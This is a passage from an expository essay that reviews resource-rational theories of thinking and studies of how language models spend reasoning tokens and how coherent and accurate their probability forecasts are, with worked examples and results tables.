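Estimating the value of each step also takes time. Horvitz and Breese (1990) point out in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* that resources used to decide how to think are no longer available for carrying out the solution. Our student gains 0.5 points by stopping after two steps instead of always taking four. If working out when to stop uses up more than 0.5 points' worth of her time, she would do better to take four steps every time.

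Bounded optimality avoids this problem by judging the whole program, including any time it spends deciding what to think about. A program with an elaborate method for allocating its time fails the standard if a simpler program would do better on the same machine. Russell and Subramanian argued in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that programs could be constructed that provably meet the standard, and they constructed some for a restricted class of designs. They also defined a weaker version that they thought might be easier to work with.

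Lieder and Griffiths apply the same idea to people. Their objective is to choose, from all the methods h that a person's brain can carry out, the one with the highest value of

E[utility of the result of h] − E[cost of running h]

Thinking has an opportunity cost, which is the value of whatever else the person could have done with the same time and mental capacity. The best method therefore depends on the problem, the person's abilities and how busy they are.

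The resource-rational view still uses expected utility theory, but applies it to methods of finding an answer. On the classical view, the student should give the answer with the highest expected utility, given everything that follows from what she knows. The resource-rational standard is instead that she should use the method with the highest expected utility, after counting the time it takes. That method may sometimes give her a wrong answer, or one that conflicts with another of her answers.

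Lieder and Griffiths suggest redefining a cognitive bias as a departure from this standard instead of from logic, probability theory or expected utility theory. Many familiar errors would then no longer count as biases, but some behavior that breaks no rule of coherence would. For example, someone who spends an hour choosing a brand of salt may be perfectly coherent, but has probably wasted most of that time.

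### When a biased answer is good enough

Anchoring is one of the best-known biases in Tversky and Kahneman's work. When people estimate a number, their answers tend to stay too close to their initial guess. Psychologists have often taken this as a sign that people think too little.

Suppose the right answer is 100 and a person starts from 60. Each adjustment closes half the remaining gap, so the estimates are 80, 90, 95 and 97.5. If the person loses 1 point for each unit of error in the final estimate and 4 points for each adjustment, the third adjustment is worth making because it reduces the error by 5, but the fourth isn't because it would reduce the error by only 2.5. The person should stop at 95. Someone who started from 140 should stop at 105, so two people with the same evidence would end up 10 apart, each with a bias towards their first guess. If they lost 8 points for each adjustment,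 they should stop at 90 and 110.

In the more complicated model that Lieder and Griffiths describe, the mind keeps proposing random changes to its current estimate and accepts or rejects each one by a rule that would eventually lead to the best Bayesian answer. Stopping early leaves a bias towards the starting point. They report that many known anchoring effects are consistent with people making the number of adjustments that best balances accuracy against time.

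A similar argument applies to deciding from a few samples. Suppose one of two levers pays out on each round, and the left one does so 70% of the time. A person who recalls or imagines a single round and pulls the lever that paid in it will pull the left lever 70% of the time and win 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of rounds. If they imagined three rounds and went with the majority, they would win about 61%. When a pull takes three seconds and each imagined round takes one, a single sample gives 8.7 wins per minute and three samples give 6.1. When a pull takes 100 seconds, three samples are slightly better, at 21.4 wins per hour against 20.7.

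Vul and colleagues (2014) derived the best number of samples more generally. According to Lieder and Griffiths's summary of that work, one sample is enough when an action takes at most three times as long to carry out as to simulate. This could explain why people often choose each option about as often as it pays off, instead of always choosing the better one. It also fits experiments in which people moved towards always choosing the better option as the money at stake increased. But the explanation is weaker for choices that repeat many times, because someone who has noticed that the left lever pays more often could pull it every time and win 70% of rounds with no further thought.

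More convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which the theory predicted a strategy that psychologists hadn't described before. Participants chose between several bets whose payoffs depended on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. They knew the chance of each colour, but had to click on a cell to reveal what a bet would pay for that colour. Lieder and colleagues had a computer search for the method with the best trade-off between winnings and clicks. When the stakes were low and one colour was much more likely than the rest, the computer found a mixture of satisficing and take-the-best, in which a person looks only at the payoffs for the most likely colour and accepts the first bet that pays enough. A follow-up experiment confirmed that people used this strategy specifically in the kinds of problems where it was best.

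People don't match the theory exactly. In a study of planning, they achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between the quality of their decisions and the time they took, and their individual planning steps agreed with the best strategy about 55% of the time. People can err by thinking too much as well as too little. Holmes and Cohen (2014) found that people gather too much evidence before making quick perceptual judgments, such as whether more dots are moving left or right.

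### Can the theory explain anything at all?

In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths' article, Bates, Sims and Jacobs objected that the approach doesn't restrict what can count as a cost or a limit. A researcher can assume limited time to explain one bias and limited memory to explain another, which risks producing a "just-so" story for each.

In the student's question, some cost per step makes her choice optimal wherever she stops. If she stops after one step, we can say that a step costs her more than 1 point. If she stops after two, it costs between 0.4 and 1, and if she stops after three, between 0.1 and 0.4. If she takes all four, it costs less than 0.1.

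Lieder and Griffiths reply that researchers should measure the limits separately, or test their estimates of the limits on behaviour they didn't use to make them. Suppose the student stops after two steps, so we infer that each step costs her between 0.4 and 1 point. We then give her a similar question worth 30 points. The third step is now worth 1.2 points and the fourth only 0.3, so she should take exactly three steps. If she stops after two again, or takes all four, that is evidence against the explanation.

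This is a good reply in principle, and the experiment with the hidden payoffs is close to such a test. But Lieder and Griffiths admit that researchers often have to estimate people's limits from the behaviour they are trying to explain. They also say that a derived method counts as a standard for judging people only once researchers have established those limits independently. So for most of the biases on their list, the claim that people make the best use of their resources is still a hypothesis.

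Another objection is that choosing how to think also takes thought, choosing how to make that choice takes more, and so on without end. Lieder and Griffiths answer that people don't solve the equation when they face a problem. They argue that people already have good methods for most situations from evolution, childhood development and learning, and may use further heuristics to choose between them.

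Memory offers an example of how little computation such a choice could take. People often feel that they know a name before they can recall it. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes a model by Callaway and colleagues in which people use this feeling to decide whether to keep searching, so they can give up on a hopeless search without calculating anything.

This answers the objection for familiar problems, but it helps less with new ones. Lieder and Griffiths accept that people who are still adapting to an environment may use their resources far from optimally. The same is true in situations that are rare or have no important consequences, because evolution and learning have had little opportunity to improve how people think in them. So we can use the theory to work out what the best method would have been in an unfamiliar situation, but the person in it may have no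 way of finding out.

### Charging a model for its tokens

The cost of a language model's thinking is easier to determine, because each token takes a measurable amount of computing time and money. The benefit still depends on the user. A correct answer might be worth a fraction of a cent in a trivia game and thousands of dollars in an engineering project, so no single amount of thinking is right for a given question.

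De Sabbata and colleagues used the value of computation as a training reward. They scored each chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, by how much it increased the model's log probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for every token. The model wrote four chains for each question. The researchers kept those that scored above the average for that question, trained the original model on them, and repeated the process for five rounds.

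They tested this on two of Meta's small Llama models, using questions on school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. They compared it with STaR, an earlier method that trains on any chain that leads to the right answer, however long.

| Model | Tokens with STaR | Tokens with the new reward | Accuracy with STaR | Accuracy with the new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 223 | 171 | 47.4% | 50.1% |
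| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 215 | 146 | 61.9% | 63.5% |

The models used 23% and 32% fewer tokens. Each accuracy figure is uncertain by about two percentage points either way, so it is safer to conclude that the models lost no accuracy than that they gained any. After training, the smaller model's reasoning chains were about half as long for questions it could have answered without any working as for harder ones, so the models hadn't simply learned to write less about everything.

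The reward isn't quite the value of computation, though. Because it uses a logarithm, a chain that raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 20% gets the same reward as one that raises it from 40% to 80%, although the second produces four times as many extra correct answers. De Sabbata and colleagues also set the penalty per token so that penalties and benefits would be of similar size, rather than basing it on the actual cost of generating tokens. The experiment shows that a model can learn to respond to a penalty on tokens, but people still have to decide how large that penalty should be.

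### Longer thinking on harder problems

Developers train many reasoning models without penalizing them for using more tokens. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) asked in *Are More Tokens Rational?* whether such models adjust how much they reason anyway. They gave a model a logical rule, such as "the output occurs if both variables are on", and a table of trials. Each trial showed which of several variables were on and whether the output occurred. The model had to find the pair of variables the rule applied to.

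A model could test each pair against all the trials, or go through the trials one at a time and eliminate the pairs that didn't fit. With 3 variables there are 3 pairs to test, but with 16 there are 120. Hu and colleagues gave 3,000 such problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Thinking, and to two related models without the same reasoning training. Another language model classified the strategy in each response, and its labels matched human labels in 86% of a sample of 100.

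The models mostly tested pairs when there were few variables and moved towards elimination as the number grew. They wrote more when there were more variables or more trials. The two reasoning models stayed close to perfect accuracy throughout. Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges without any reward for saving effort.

That conclusion seems too strong. Almost any step-by-step method, even a wasteful one, takes longer on a bigger problem. The researchers didn't compare how much computation each strategy used and how accurate it was on the same problems, which they would have needed to do to show that the models were using their resources well. The size of the problem and the number of trials also explained only a modest part of the variation in strategy.

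The models used elimination less for the rule "exactly one of the two variables is on" and for its opposite, and the Qwen models almost never used it for these rules. Hu and colleagues suggest that a single trial eliminates few pairs under these rules, so elimination isn't worth the effort. But suppose that four of eight variables are on. There are 28 possible pairs. Under the "exactly one" rule, 16 pairs remain if the output occurs and 12 if it doesn't. Under the "both" rule, 6 remain if it occurs and 22 if it doesn't, so more pairs remain on average. The "exactly one" rule therefore eliminates pairs at least as quickly. However, it doesn't rule out whole variables, which makes the remaining pairs harder to keep track of, and the models may have avoided elimination because of that extra effort instead.

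### Longer thinking on failed attempts

A model that thinks longer about harder problems may still use its effort badly, because some hard problems are hopeless and others need only a little more work. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) separates these cases by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem, using existing data from people and six open-weight reasoning models.

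The main task was 400 visual puzzles, each of which required inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. The models tended to write more on the puzzles that took people longer, but the correlation was weak, between 0.16 and 0.30 for the five models with enough data. On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts took about a quarter longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' failed attempts were about a quarter longer than their successful ones. The models' failed attempts also contained more expressions of hesitation, such as "wait" and "hmm", even after Wang adjusted for length.

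People seem to give up on some attempts and persist with others. In the quickest quarter of their failed attempts, they typically made 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. A task about everyday physical and social situations gave a similar contrast between people and models, though the human difference was small enough to be due to chance. On a third task, about relations between things, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately. Each model made only 5 to 8 errors on that task, so the result is weak evidence.

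The length of failed attempts doesn't prove that the models were wasting tokens. A sensible reasoner might stop as soon as it found a convincing answer and otherwise continue, so its failures would be long even if every extra step had been worth trying. The data also contain only one attempt by each model at each puzzle, so the result for models comes from comparing different models on the same puzzle and can't show whether any one model writes more when it is going to fail.

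Wang proposes a more conclusive experiment, in which researchers would randomly assign token limits to repeated attempts by the same model at the same problem and measure how the chance of a correct answer changed with the limit. If accuracy kept rising, the long failures would be part of a good policy. If it levelled off while the models kept writing, the extra tokens would be wasted. In related work that Wang cites, Vankov and colleagues (2026) found that increasing reasoning effort made little difference to accuracy in five of six tasks. The researchers whose claims they criticised replied that the length of the reasoning is linked to accuracy, so whether longer reasoning helps is still in dispute.

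### Sharing a budget between questions

On an exam, thinking longer about one question leaves less time for the others. Suppose a model has 3,000 tokens left. It could use them all on one 15-point question, or answer three 8-point questions that take 1,000 tokens each. The second plan earns 24 points, but a model that takes the questions in order will use all its tokens on the 15-point question if that one comes first.

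In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. The models could see all the questions, the points for each and the total token budget, and could work in any order. Five were fairly small open models, and the other two were preview versions of DeepSeek-V4. The researchers split each model's working by question and calculated how the number of tokens used on each question correlated with other factors, on a scale from −1 to 1.

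| Correlation of tokens spent with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| How late the question came | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| How hard it was | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| How many points it was worth | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The models used more tokens on harder questions, but the number of points a question was worth had almost no effect. They mostly worked through the questions in the order given and ran out of tokens before the end. In the longest exams, the five open models seriously attempted only 40% of the questions, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash only 23%.

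On this evidence, the length of a model's thinking is more closely related to the difficulty of the question than to the benefit of thinking longer. The result about points is especially clear because the prompt stated the points, whereas a model might not know in advance how hard a question will be.

Fan and colleagues also had each model attempt every question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens. In one set of ten-question exams, 32% of the tokens went to questions that the same model had failed even with this allowance. That figure is harder to interpret as waste, since nobody can be certain beforehand which questions they will fail. But the models also did no better than chance at choosing the questions that offered the most points per token.

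Telling the models to plan how to divide their thinking among the questions increased the share of questions that the open models attempted in the longest exams from 40% to 54%, but it didn't make them favour the valuable ones. When the hardest questions came first and were worth the least, the two DeepSeek-V4 models still worked largely in order, and they scored 16 to 19 points lower out of 100 than when the easy, valuable questions came first. Some of the open models coped better. Qwen3-32B, for example, tended to start with the later questions when the hardest came first, and its score didn't fall.

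Dividing the tokens equally would sometimes have been better. In the 20-question exams, every model scored lower with a shared budget than when it answered each question separately with a twentieth of the tokens. The average difference was 5 points, part of which could be due to the confusion of having 20 questions in one prompt. With 5 questions, models scored slightly higher on average with the shared budget.

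Training can improve how a model divides a limited number of tokens among problems. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict, before starting a problem, how many tokens it would need, and to skip problems it was unlikely to solve. They then gave it sets of three problems with a shared token limit and rewarded correct answers accompanied by accurate predictions. When harder problems came early and the limit was 512 tokens, its average score rose from 0.15 to 0.93 out of 3. The much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, without this training, scored 0.49.

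Training under a token limit seems to account for much of the improvement, and the cost predictions help most when tokens are very scarce. Zhao and colleagues also trained a version without the predictions, rewarding only correct answers within the limit, and it scored 0.68 on the same test. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it did slightly better than the version with predictions, scoring 1.19 against 1.12.

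### When more thinking does harm

For an ideal reasoner, thinking that takes no time or effort can't make a decision worse on average. The traveller who works out whether her bus connects can always ignore the result and take the train. Language models are not ideal in this way. In Bogdan's experiments, for example, longer reasoning lowered accuracy on one-off forecasts and open-ended dilemmas.

*Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found another in AI agents, models that carry out a task through a series of actions. At each step, an agent could either act at once or first use extra computation to try out and compare possible actions. Developers often have an agent use this extra computation when it is uncertain. They judge its uncertainty by how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Li and colleagues measured whether the extra computation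 improved the outcome, using six kinds of task and three models.

When a small Qwen3 model was more uncertain, extra computation tended to help it more on programming tasks but less on questions that required finding evidence. The direction of this relationship also differed between models on a fact-checking task, where the correlation between uncertainty and benefit was −0.16 for one model and 0.43 for another. Where the relationship was strong, using extra computation in exactly the wrong situations cut the success rate by 23 to 37 percentage points.

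Their explanation is that an agent can be uncertain for two reasons. If it has several workable options, such as different ways to write a program, trying them out helps it find the best. But if it lacks the information it needs, its trials are based on guesses. The same model also proposes and judges the actions, so it can end up rejecting a good one.

Li and colleagues therefore measured the benefit of extra computation directly. During a trial period, they had the agent use extra computation at random moments and compared the result with what would have happened from the same point without it. They then fitted a simple rule for each combination of task and model, using features such as how many steps the agent had already taken. These rules gave a better balance between success and computation used than rules that assumed uncertainty always meant the same thing.

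## How coherent are language models' probabilities, and are the coherent models more accurate?

Experiments on people's coherence are usually small, because people get tired and remember their earlier answers. Researchers can ask a language model thousands of related questions, each in a new session that doesn't include the earlier answers. They can therefore measure incoherence precisely in many models and check whether the more coherent ones are also more accurate.

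### Fourteen questions about a stock

Andrews and Sarkar, who measure incoherence by arbitrage profit, tested 15 models on forecasting stock returns. They drew 50 trading days from August to December 2025 and two stocks for each day, for 100 stock-days in total. For each stock-day, the models saw the stock's last 60 daily returns, but not the company's name, and forecast the next day's return. The researchers divided the returns by their standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) and split the possible results into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or more.

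Four ranges can be combined into 16 events. Excluding the impossible event and the certain one leaves 14, such as "below −1" or "anything except 0 to 1". The model judged each one in a separate session.

The earlier example of arbitrage profit comes from one unusually incoherent set of these answers, with probabilities of 0.4000 for the range from −1 to 0, 0.3833 for the range from 0 to 1, and 0.8167 for the combined range. An opponent can buy a third of a ticket on each of the first two ranges for a total of (0.4000 + 0.3833)/3 = 0.2611, and sell a third of a ticket on the combined range for 0.8167/3 = 0.2722. The opponent pays any winnings from the first two tickets to the buyer of the third, and so keeps the difference of 0.0111 in every outcome.

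The three probabilities equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. The model was given 60 past returns, so it seems to have counted how many fell in each range and miscounted, because 24 and 23 make 47, not 49. At least in this case, the incoherence looks more like a counting error than a confused view of the stock.

The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Its average arbitrage profit was 0.002 per unit staked, of which rounding to four decimal places could explain at most 0.00005. The profit reached 0.01 on only 6 of the 100 stock-days. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, had an average profit of 0.199, about a hundred times as large.

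Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. Andrews and Sarkar could tell with reasonable confidence which model was more coherent in 101 of the 105 pairs, but which was more accurate in only 32. Even so, the models' rankings on coherence and accuracy were similar, with a correlation of 0.91.

The narrow range of Brier scores is probably due more to the stocks than to the models. If the scaled returns followed a standard bell curve, a forecaster who knew only that curve would score about 0.205 on these 14 events. None of the models scored far from that level, so a better forecaster had little room to stand out, while coherence could vary much more.

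Part of the correlation is arithmetic, because moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest coherent one always reduces its squared error. For Mistral Small 3.2, at least one of the 14 numbers has to move by about 0.2 on average, which improves the Brier score by at least 0.2²/14, or about 0.003. That is about 15% of the 0.019 gap between the best and worst models, and the share would be larger if many of the numbers had to move. Some of the newer models may also have seen these returns in training, which would distort the comparison of accuracy.

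### What makes the answers less coherent

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions, using only GPT-OSS-120B. Incoherence rose when the questions linked two stocks. The probability that stock A falls sharply must equal the sum of the probabilities that A falls sharply while stock B lands in each of its four ranges. To separate the effect of such links from that of asking more questions, the researchers compared sets of eight questions. Some sets contained all four parts of one sum, while others took one part from each of four different sums. The average profit was 0.0010 higher for the sets with a complete sum, and 0.0021 higher in a similar comparison that linked two days.

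Irrelevant remarks reduced coherence more. The researchers added one of seven short notes from the person asking, and most of the notes made the answers significantly less coherent, including one about having had coffee that morning. The two that reduced coherence most were a note expressing optimism and one from someone who admitted knowing little about forecasting but added that "my gut says the probability is around 70%". The largest increases in incoherence were about tenfold.

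A suggested number can cause incoherence even if it moves answers only slightly. Suppose a model would give 0.3 to an event and 0.7 to its opposite, and a note reporting a gut feeling of 0.7 pulls each answer a fifth of the way towards that number. The first answer rises to 0.38 and the second stays the same, so the two add up to 1.08. A model that treated the gut feeling as real evidence about the event would have to lower its probability for the opposite.

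Useful information had mixed effects on the model's coherence. Giving it the number of past returns in each range made it more coherent, which fits the idea that it sometimes miscounts. But telling it to count the returns itself and then apply its judgment made it much less coherent, and so did giving it a news headline about the company.

Random noise doesn't explain most of these errors. When the researchers repeated the questions five times, 95% of the answers were identical in every run, so averaging the runs helped only a little. Asking all 14 questions in one prompt nearly eliminated the incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B can evidently give coherent probabilities when the questions appear together, but it doesn't work out the related probabilities when given only one question.

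### Ten checks and two sets of questions

An earlier study, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), tested whether coherence correlates with accuracy on questions about world events. The researchers tested models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without written reasoning. They took 242 questions from two forecasting websites and generated another 1,000 from news articles. All of the events happened after the models' training data ended, so the researchers could compare the forecasts with the outcomes.

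They combined the questions into groups that each had to satisfy one of ten rules, and calculated how much an opponent could earn from each violation. The opponent trades with an automated market whose prices move with each trade, so errors near 0 and 1 count for more. For example, giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite lets the opponent earn about 0.01, while giving 89% and 1% lets it earn nearly six times as much, although both totals are ten points away from 100%.

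The table shows how closely each check tracked the models' Brier scores. A positive correlation means that less consistent models were also less accurate.

| Check | What has to hold | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | two wordings of P get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | if P implies Q, Q is at least as likely as P | 0.51 | 0.21 |
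| And-or | P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | "P and Q" is no more likely than either, and no less likely than P plus Q minus 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "P or Q" is at least as likely as either, and no more likely than their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
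| Chained conditional | the same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P equals the average of "P given Q" and "P given not-Q", weighted by how likely Q is | 0.20 | −0.11 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, while the negation check gave opposite results on the two sets. Paleka and colleagues suggest this may be because a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks, including negation. Such a forecaster passes seven of the ten, failing only the But check, where 0.5 should equal 0.5 + 0.5, and the two conditional checks, where 0.5 × 0.5 should equal 0.5. On the news questions, these three checks had the highest correlations with accuracy. On the website questions, the two conditional checks had the highest correlations, while the But check predicted accuracy poorly.

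The checks that correlate best with accuracy seem mostly to be ones that a forecaster can't pass by being vague. A model can satisfy the negation rule by staying close to 50%, or by habitually subtracting from 100%, without knowing anything about the event. To satisfy the conditional rule, it has to judge how much one event affects the chance of another, which requires some knowledge of both.

An older explanation of models' errors also predicts this pattern. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024), four models, the most advanced of them GPT-4, judged the probabilities of 24 pairs of events, such as a rainy day and a cold day in England. The models deviated from the rules of probability in ways that resembled people's errors. On average, rules with the same number of terms on each side roughly held, while rules with an extra term on one side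 failed. The larger models made smaller errors.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that something pulls every probability judgment towards 0.5. For example, a forecaster might think of eight possible futures, count those in which an event happens, and then add one success and one failure to avoid extreme answers. If the forecaster's true belief is θ, the answer will average 0.8θ + 0.1. Beliefs of 0.3 for P, 0.2 for "Q but not P" and 0.5 for "P or Q" will therefore produce average answers of 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50. The first two add up to 0.60 instead of the 0.50 given for "P or Q", so the But rule fails. The negation rule still holds, because beliefs of 0.3 and 0.7 become answers of 0.34 and 0.66, which add up to 1.

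Zhu and Griffiths conjecture that training a model to predict the next word produces this pull, because it can amount to a hidden form of Bayesian inference. This explanation is more speculative, since it assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter, which isn't strictly true of words in a sentence. They also acknowledge that a rival theory based on random noise predicts the same general pattern.

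### Does general ability explain both?

More capable models might be both better at forecasting and more consistent, without either skill helping the other. Paleka and colleagues compared their results with the models' error rates on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, which correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The ten consistency checks combined did only slightly better, at 0.62 and 0.49. The conditional check did much better than the exam, but it was the best of the ten checks on the website questions, and the researchers tested few enough forecasters that one unusual model could change a correlation a lot. When they used some of the checks to correct a model's forecasts, the model became more consistent on those checks but not reliably more accurate.

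General ability doesn't fully explain the stock market results. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of a group that included newer and stronger models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A more specific skill may be responsible, which is carefully counting the past returns in each range. A model that does this will give probabilities that fit together and are about as accurate as anyone can expect for a stock. Each model also used its provider's default reasoning setting, so the rankings may partly reflect how much each one reasoned before answering.

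Comparing a model's answers with one another avoids the problem of general ability. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) did this with seven recent models. In one problem, newspapers disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from their track records how careful each one is. The correct probability that one newspaper, the *Gazette*, is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the *Gazette* is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall chance of closing is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each probability in a separate session and compared the model's direct answer with the one its other answers implied.

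For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two differed by less than 2 percentage points on average, so the best current models are fairly coherent on this test. The other models did worse, especially when problems used words such as "usually" instead of numbers. Within every model, less coherent answers tended to be less accurate, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. The average error was two to five times as large on the problems a model answered least coherently as on those it answered most coherently.

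Each comparison is within one model, so general ability can't explain this result. Problem difficulty could, because a hard problem may produce both kinds of error. Potash points out that the result is also partly guaranteed, because if two answers to the same question are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. Incoherence is therefore a useful warning even when nobody knows the right answer, but a model can also be coherent and wrong. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were equally incoherent on average, yet Gemini's errors were nearly twice as large.

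Potash also asked some questions in three wordings. GLM's inconsistencies mostly changed direction with the wording, so averaging several answers would remove much of the problem. Gemini's tended to persist across wordings, so averaging would not remove them. Longer reasoning showed no sign of helping. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came third, used about 16,900. Wordings that led a model to reason for longer did not produce more coherent answers.

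In these newer results, different models were biased in different directions. When asked directly for the probability that several claims were all true, Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to give a higher number than its other probabilities implied, while Gemini tended to give a lower one.

### Two readings of the same model

All of these tests treat the number a model writes as its probability. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, compared this number with the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens "yes" and "no". They gave Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, 160 short texts, each fitting exactly one of three labels. For each label, they asked the model whether it was true that the label applied and whether it was true that the label did not apply.

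| | Written probabilities | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Average total for a statement and its negation | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Average size of the gap from 1 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| "Yes" to both, out of 480 pairs | 47 | 4 |
| "No" to both, out of 480 pairs | 10 | 196 |

The model's probabilities broke the same rule under both methods, but in opposite directions. The token probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to too little. When the label was "entailment", which means that one sentence follows from another, the model gave an average of 0.11 to the statement that the label applied and 0.42 to the statement that it didn't. The probabilities it wrote out as numbers added up to slightly too much.

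If the model has a definite belief, at least one of these methods must be misrepresenting it. Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence comes partly from the method. The written numbers come closer to satisfying the rule, but they are crude, since the model used only eight different values and 70% of its answers were either 0.05 or 0.95. The researchers had switched off the model's reasoning, and the model might have done better with reasoning on.

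Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that when a model's measured probabilities break a coherence rule, either the model's beliefs are incoherent or the method doesn't report them faithfully. We can't determine which from the test alone.

Researchers compared three ways of measuring a model's confidence on questions that take two steps to answer. Giving the model the answer to the first step should never make it less confident of the final answer. When the model stated its confidence in words, it broke this rule on 4.9% of questions. When the researchers asked it each question 16 times and used the share of matching answers as its confidence, it broke the rule on 31%.

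The stated confidence looked better only because it was almost always close to 100%, which left it little room to fall. It also failed badly when the model gave several different answers to the same question. Its stated confidence in them should have added up to 100%, but the total was off by about 500 percentage points on average. Repeated answers are an imperfect measure too, because how often a model gives an answer needn't equal how strongly it believes it. Andrews and Sarkar describe coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not match any beliefs it has, and that seems the right way to describe all of these results.

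### Is a model one reasoner in every session?

Answers from separate sessions may not need to agree. If one person gives rain a 70% chance and another gives no rain a 40% chance, neither has contradicted herself. A model in a new session has no access to its answers from the last one, so it can't detect a conflict.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, distinguishes the agent of the model, which would be the same in every session, from the agent of the context, which would last for one conversation. He argues that a system built to predict words is bound to be incoherent across sessions. In one of his examples, a model gives the word "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked whether A is true, 0.4 for B, and 0.8 for "A or B". These probabilities are coherent if A and B can't both be true. But if the software always picks the most likely word, the model will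 contradict itself by answering no to A, no to B, and yes to "A or B".

The example shows that coherent token probabilities can produce incoherent answers. It is less clear that this must happen when a model reports numbers, because a model that wrote 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8 would be coherent. Goldstein extends his argument to numbers by assuming that an ideal model would be uncertain which probability claim should come next. He accepts that a model may avoid the problem within one conversation.

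Results from GPT-5 suggest that seeing its earlier answers helps a model give coherent probabilities. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked GPT-5 how likely each candidate was to win various states in the 2020 American election, and let it see its last seven answers. The sum of its probabilities for Trump and Biden winning the same state differed from 1 by 0.00004 on average, compared with 0.248 for people. But when it judged two results together, it rated the pair as more likely than one of the results alone in 18.8% of cases, compared with 58.5% for people.

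The order of the questions may explain much of the contrast. GPT-5 answered the six questions about single states first. Its number for Trump was still in its context when it gave the one for Biden, so it only had to subtract. By the time it reached most of the combinations, those six answers were no longer in its context.

Coherence is therefore a fairly weak achievement when a model sees all the questions at once, because it can then make its numbers add up. Asking the questions in separate sessions tests whether it reaches compatible forecasts without being reminded to. Collins and colleagues found something similar in students, whose coherence was a better indicator of their knowledge when other questions separated the related ones.

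There is also good reason to hold a model to a higher standard than two strangers, who usually know different things. Every session runs the same program, and in these tests each received the same evidence. GPT-OSS-120B also gave the same answer to a repeated question nearly every time, so its sessions behave much more like one consistent forecaster than like a crowd.

Who uses the model's answers may matter more than whether that makes it a single reasoner. An insurer might get the probability of a flood from one session and the probability of no flood from another, and price two policies accordingly. If the two probabilities don't sum to one, the insurer could lose money on the pair whether or not it floods, even though the model never contradicted itself within a conversation. Someone who acts on a single answer can't lose money this way, and for them the accuracy of that one probability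 matters much more.

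## Does making a model more coherent make it more accurate?

When a language model's answers are incoherent, they are often inaccurate too, but that doesn't mean making the model more coherent would make it more accurate. Lowering a patient's fever, for example, doesn't cure the infection that caused it. To find out, researchers have to change a model's coherence and measure the effect on its accuracy. Some have corrected a model's answers after it gave them, and others have changed its training.

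### Correcting the forecasts

Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, a program that adjusts a model's forecasts. It takes a question, generates logically related ones and asks the model for a probability for each. It then finds the coherent probabilities that an opponent would bet on to make the largest guaranteed profit. It reports only the new probability for the original question.

For a question and its negation, the correction is a kind of average of the model's direct forecast and the forecast implied by its answer to the negation. If a model gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%, the second answer implies 40% for the event, and the corrected forecast is about 45%.

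One round of correction doesn't guarantee coherence. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording of it, and 0.7 to a rewording of the rewording. The program uses the second number to correct the first to about 0.55, and the third to correct the second to about 0.65. These two still disagree, so the researchers repeated the process on the corrected forecasts.

They tested the program on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with questions generated from news articles. The table gives the results after four rounds. Lower numbers are better in every column.

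| Check used for the correction | Violation of that check | Average violation, all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 before, 0.004 after | 0.046 | 0.201 |
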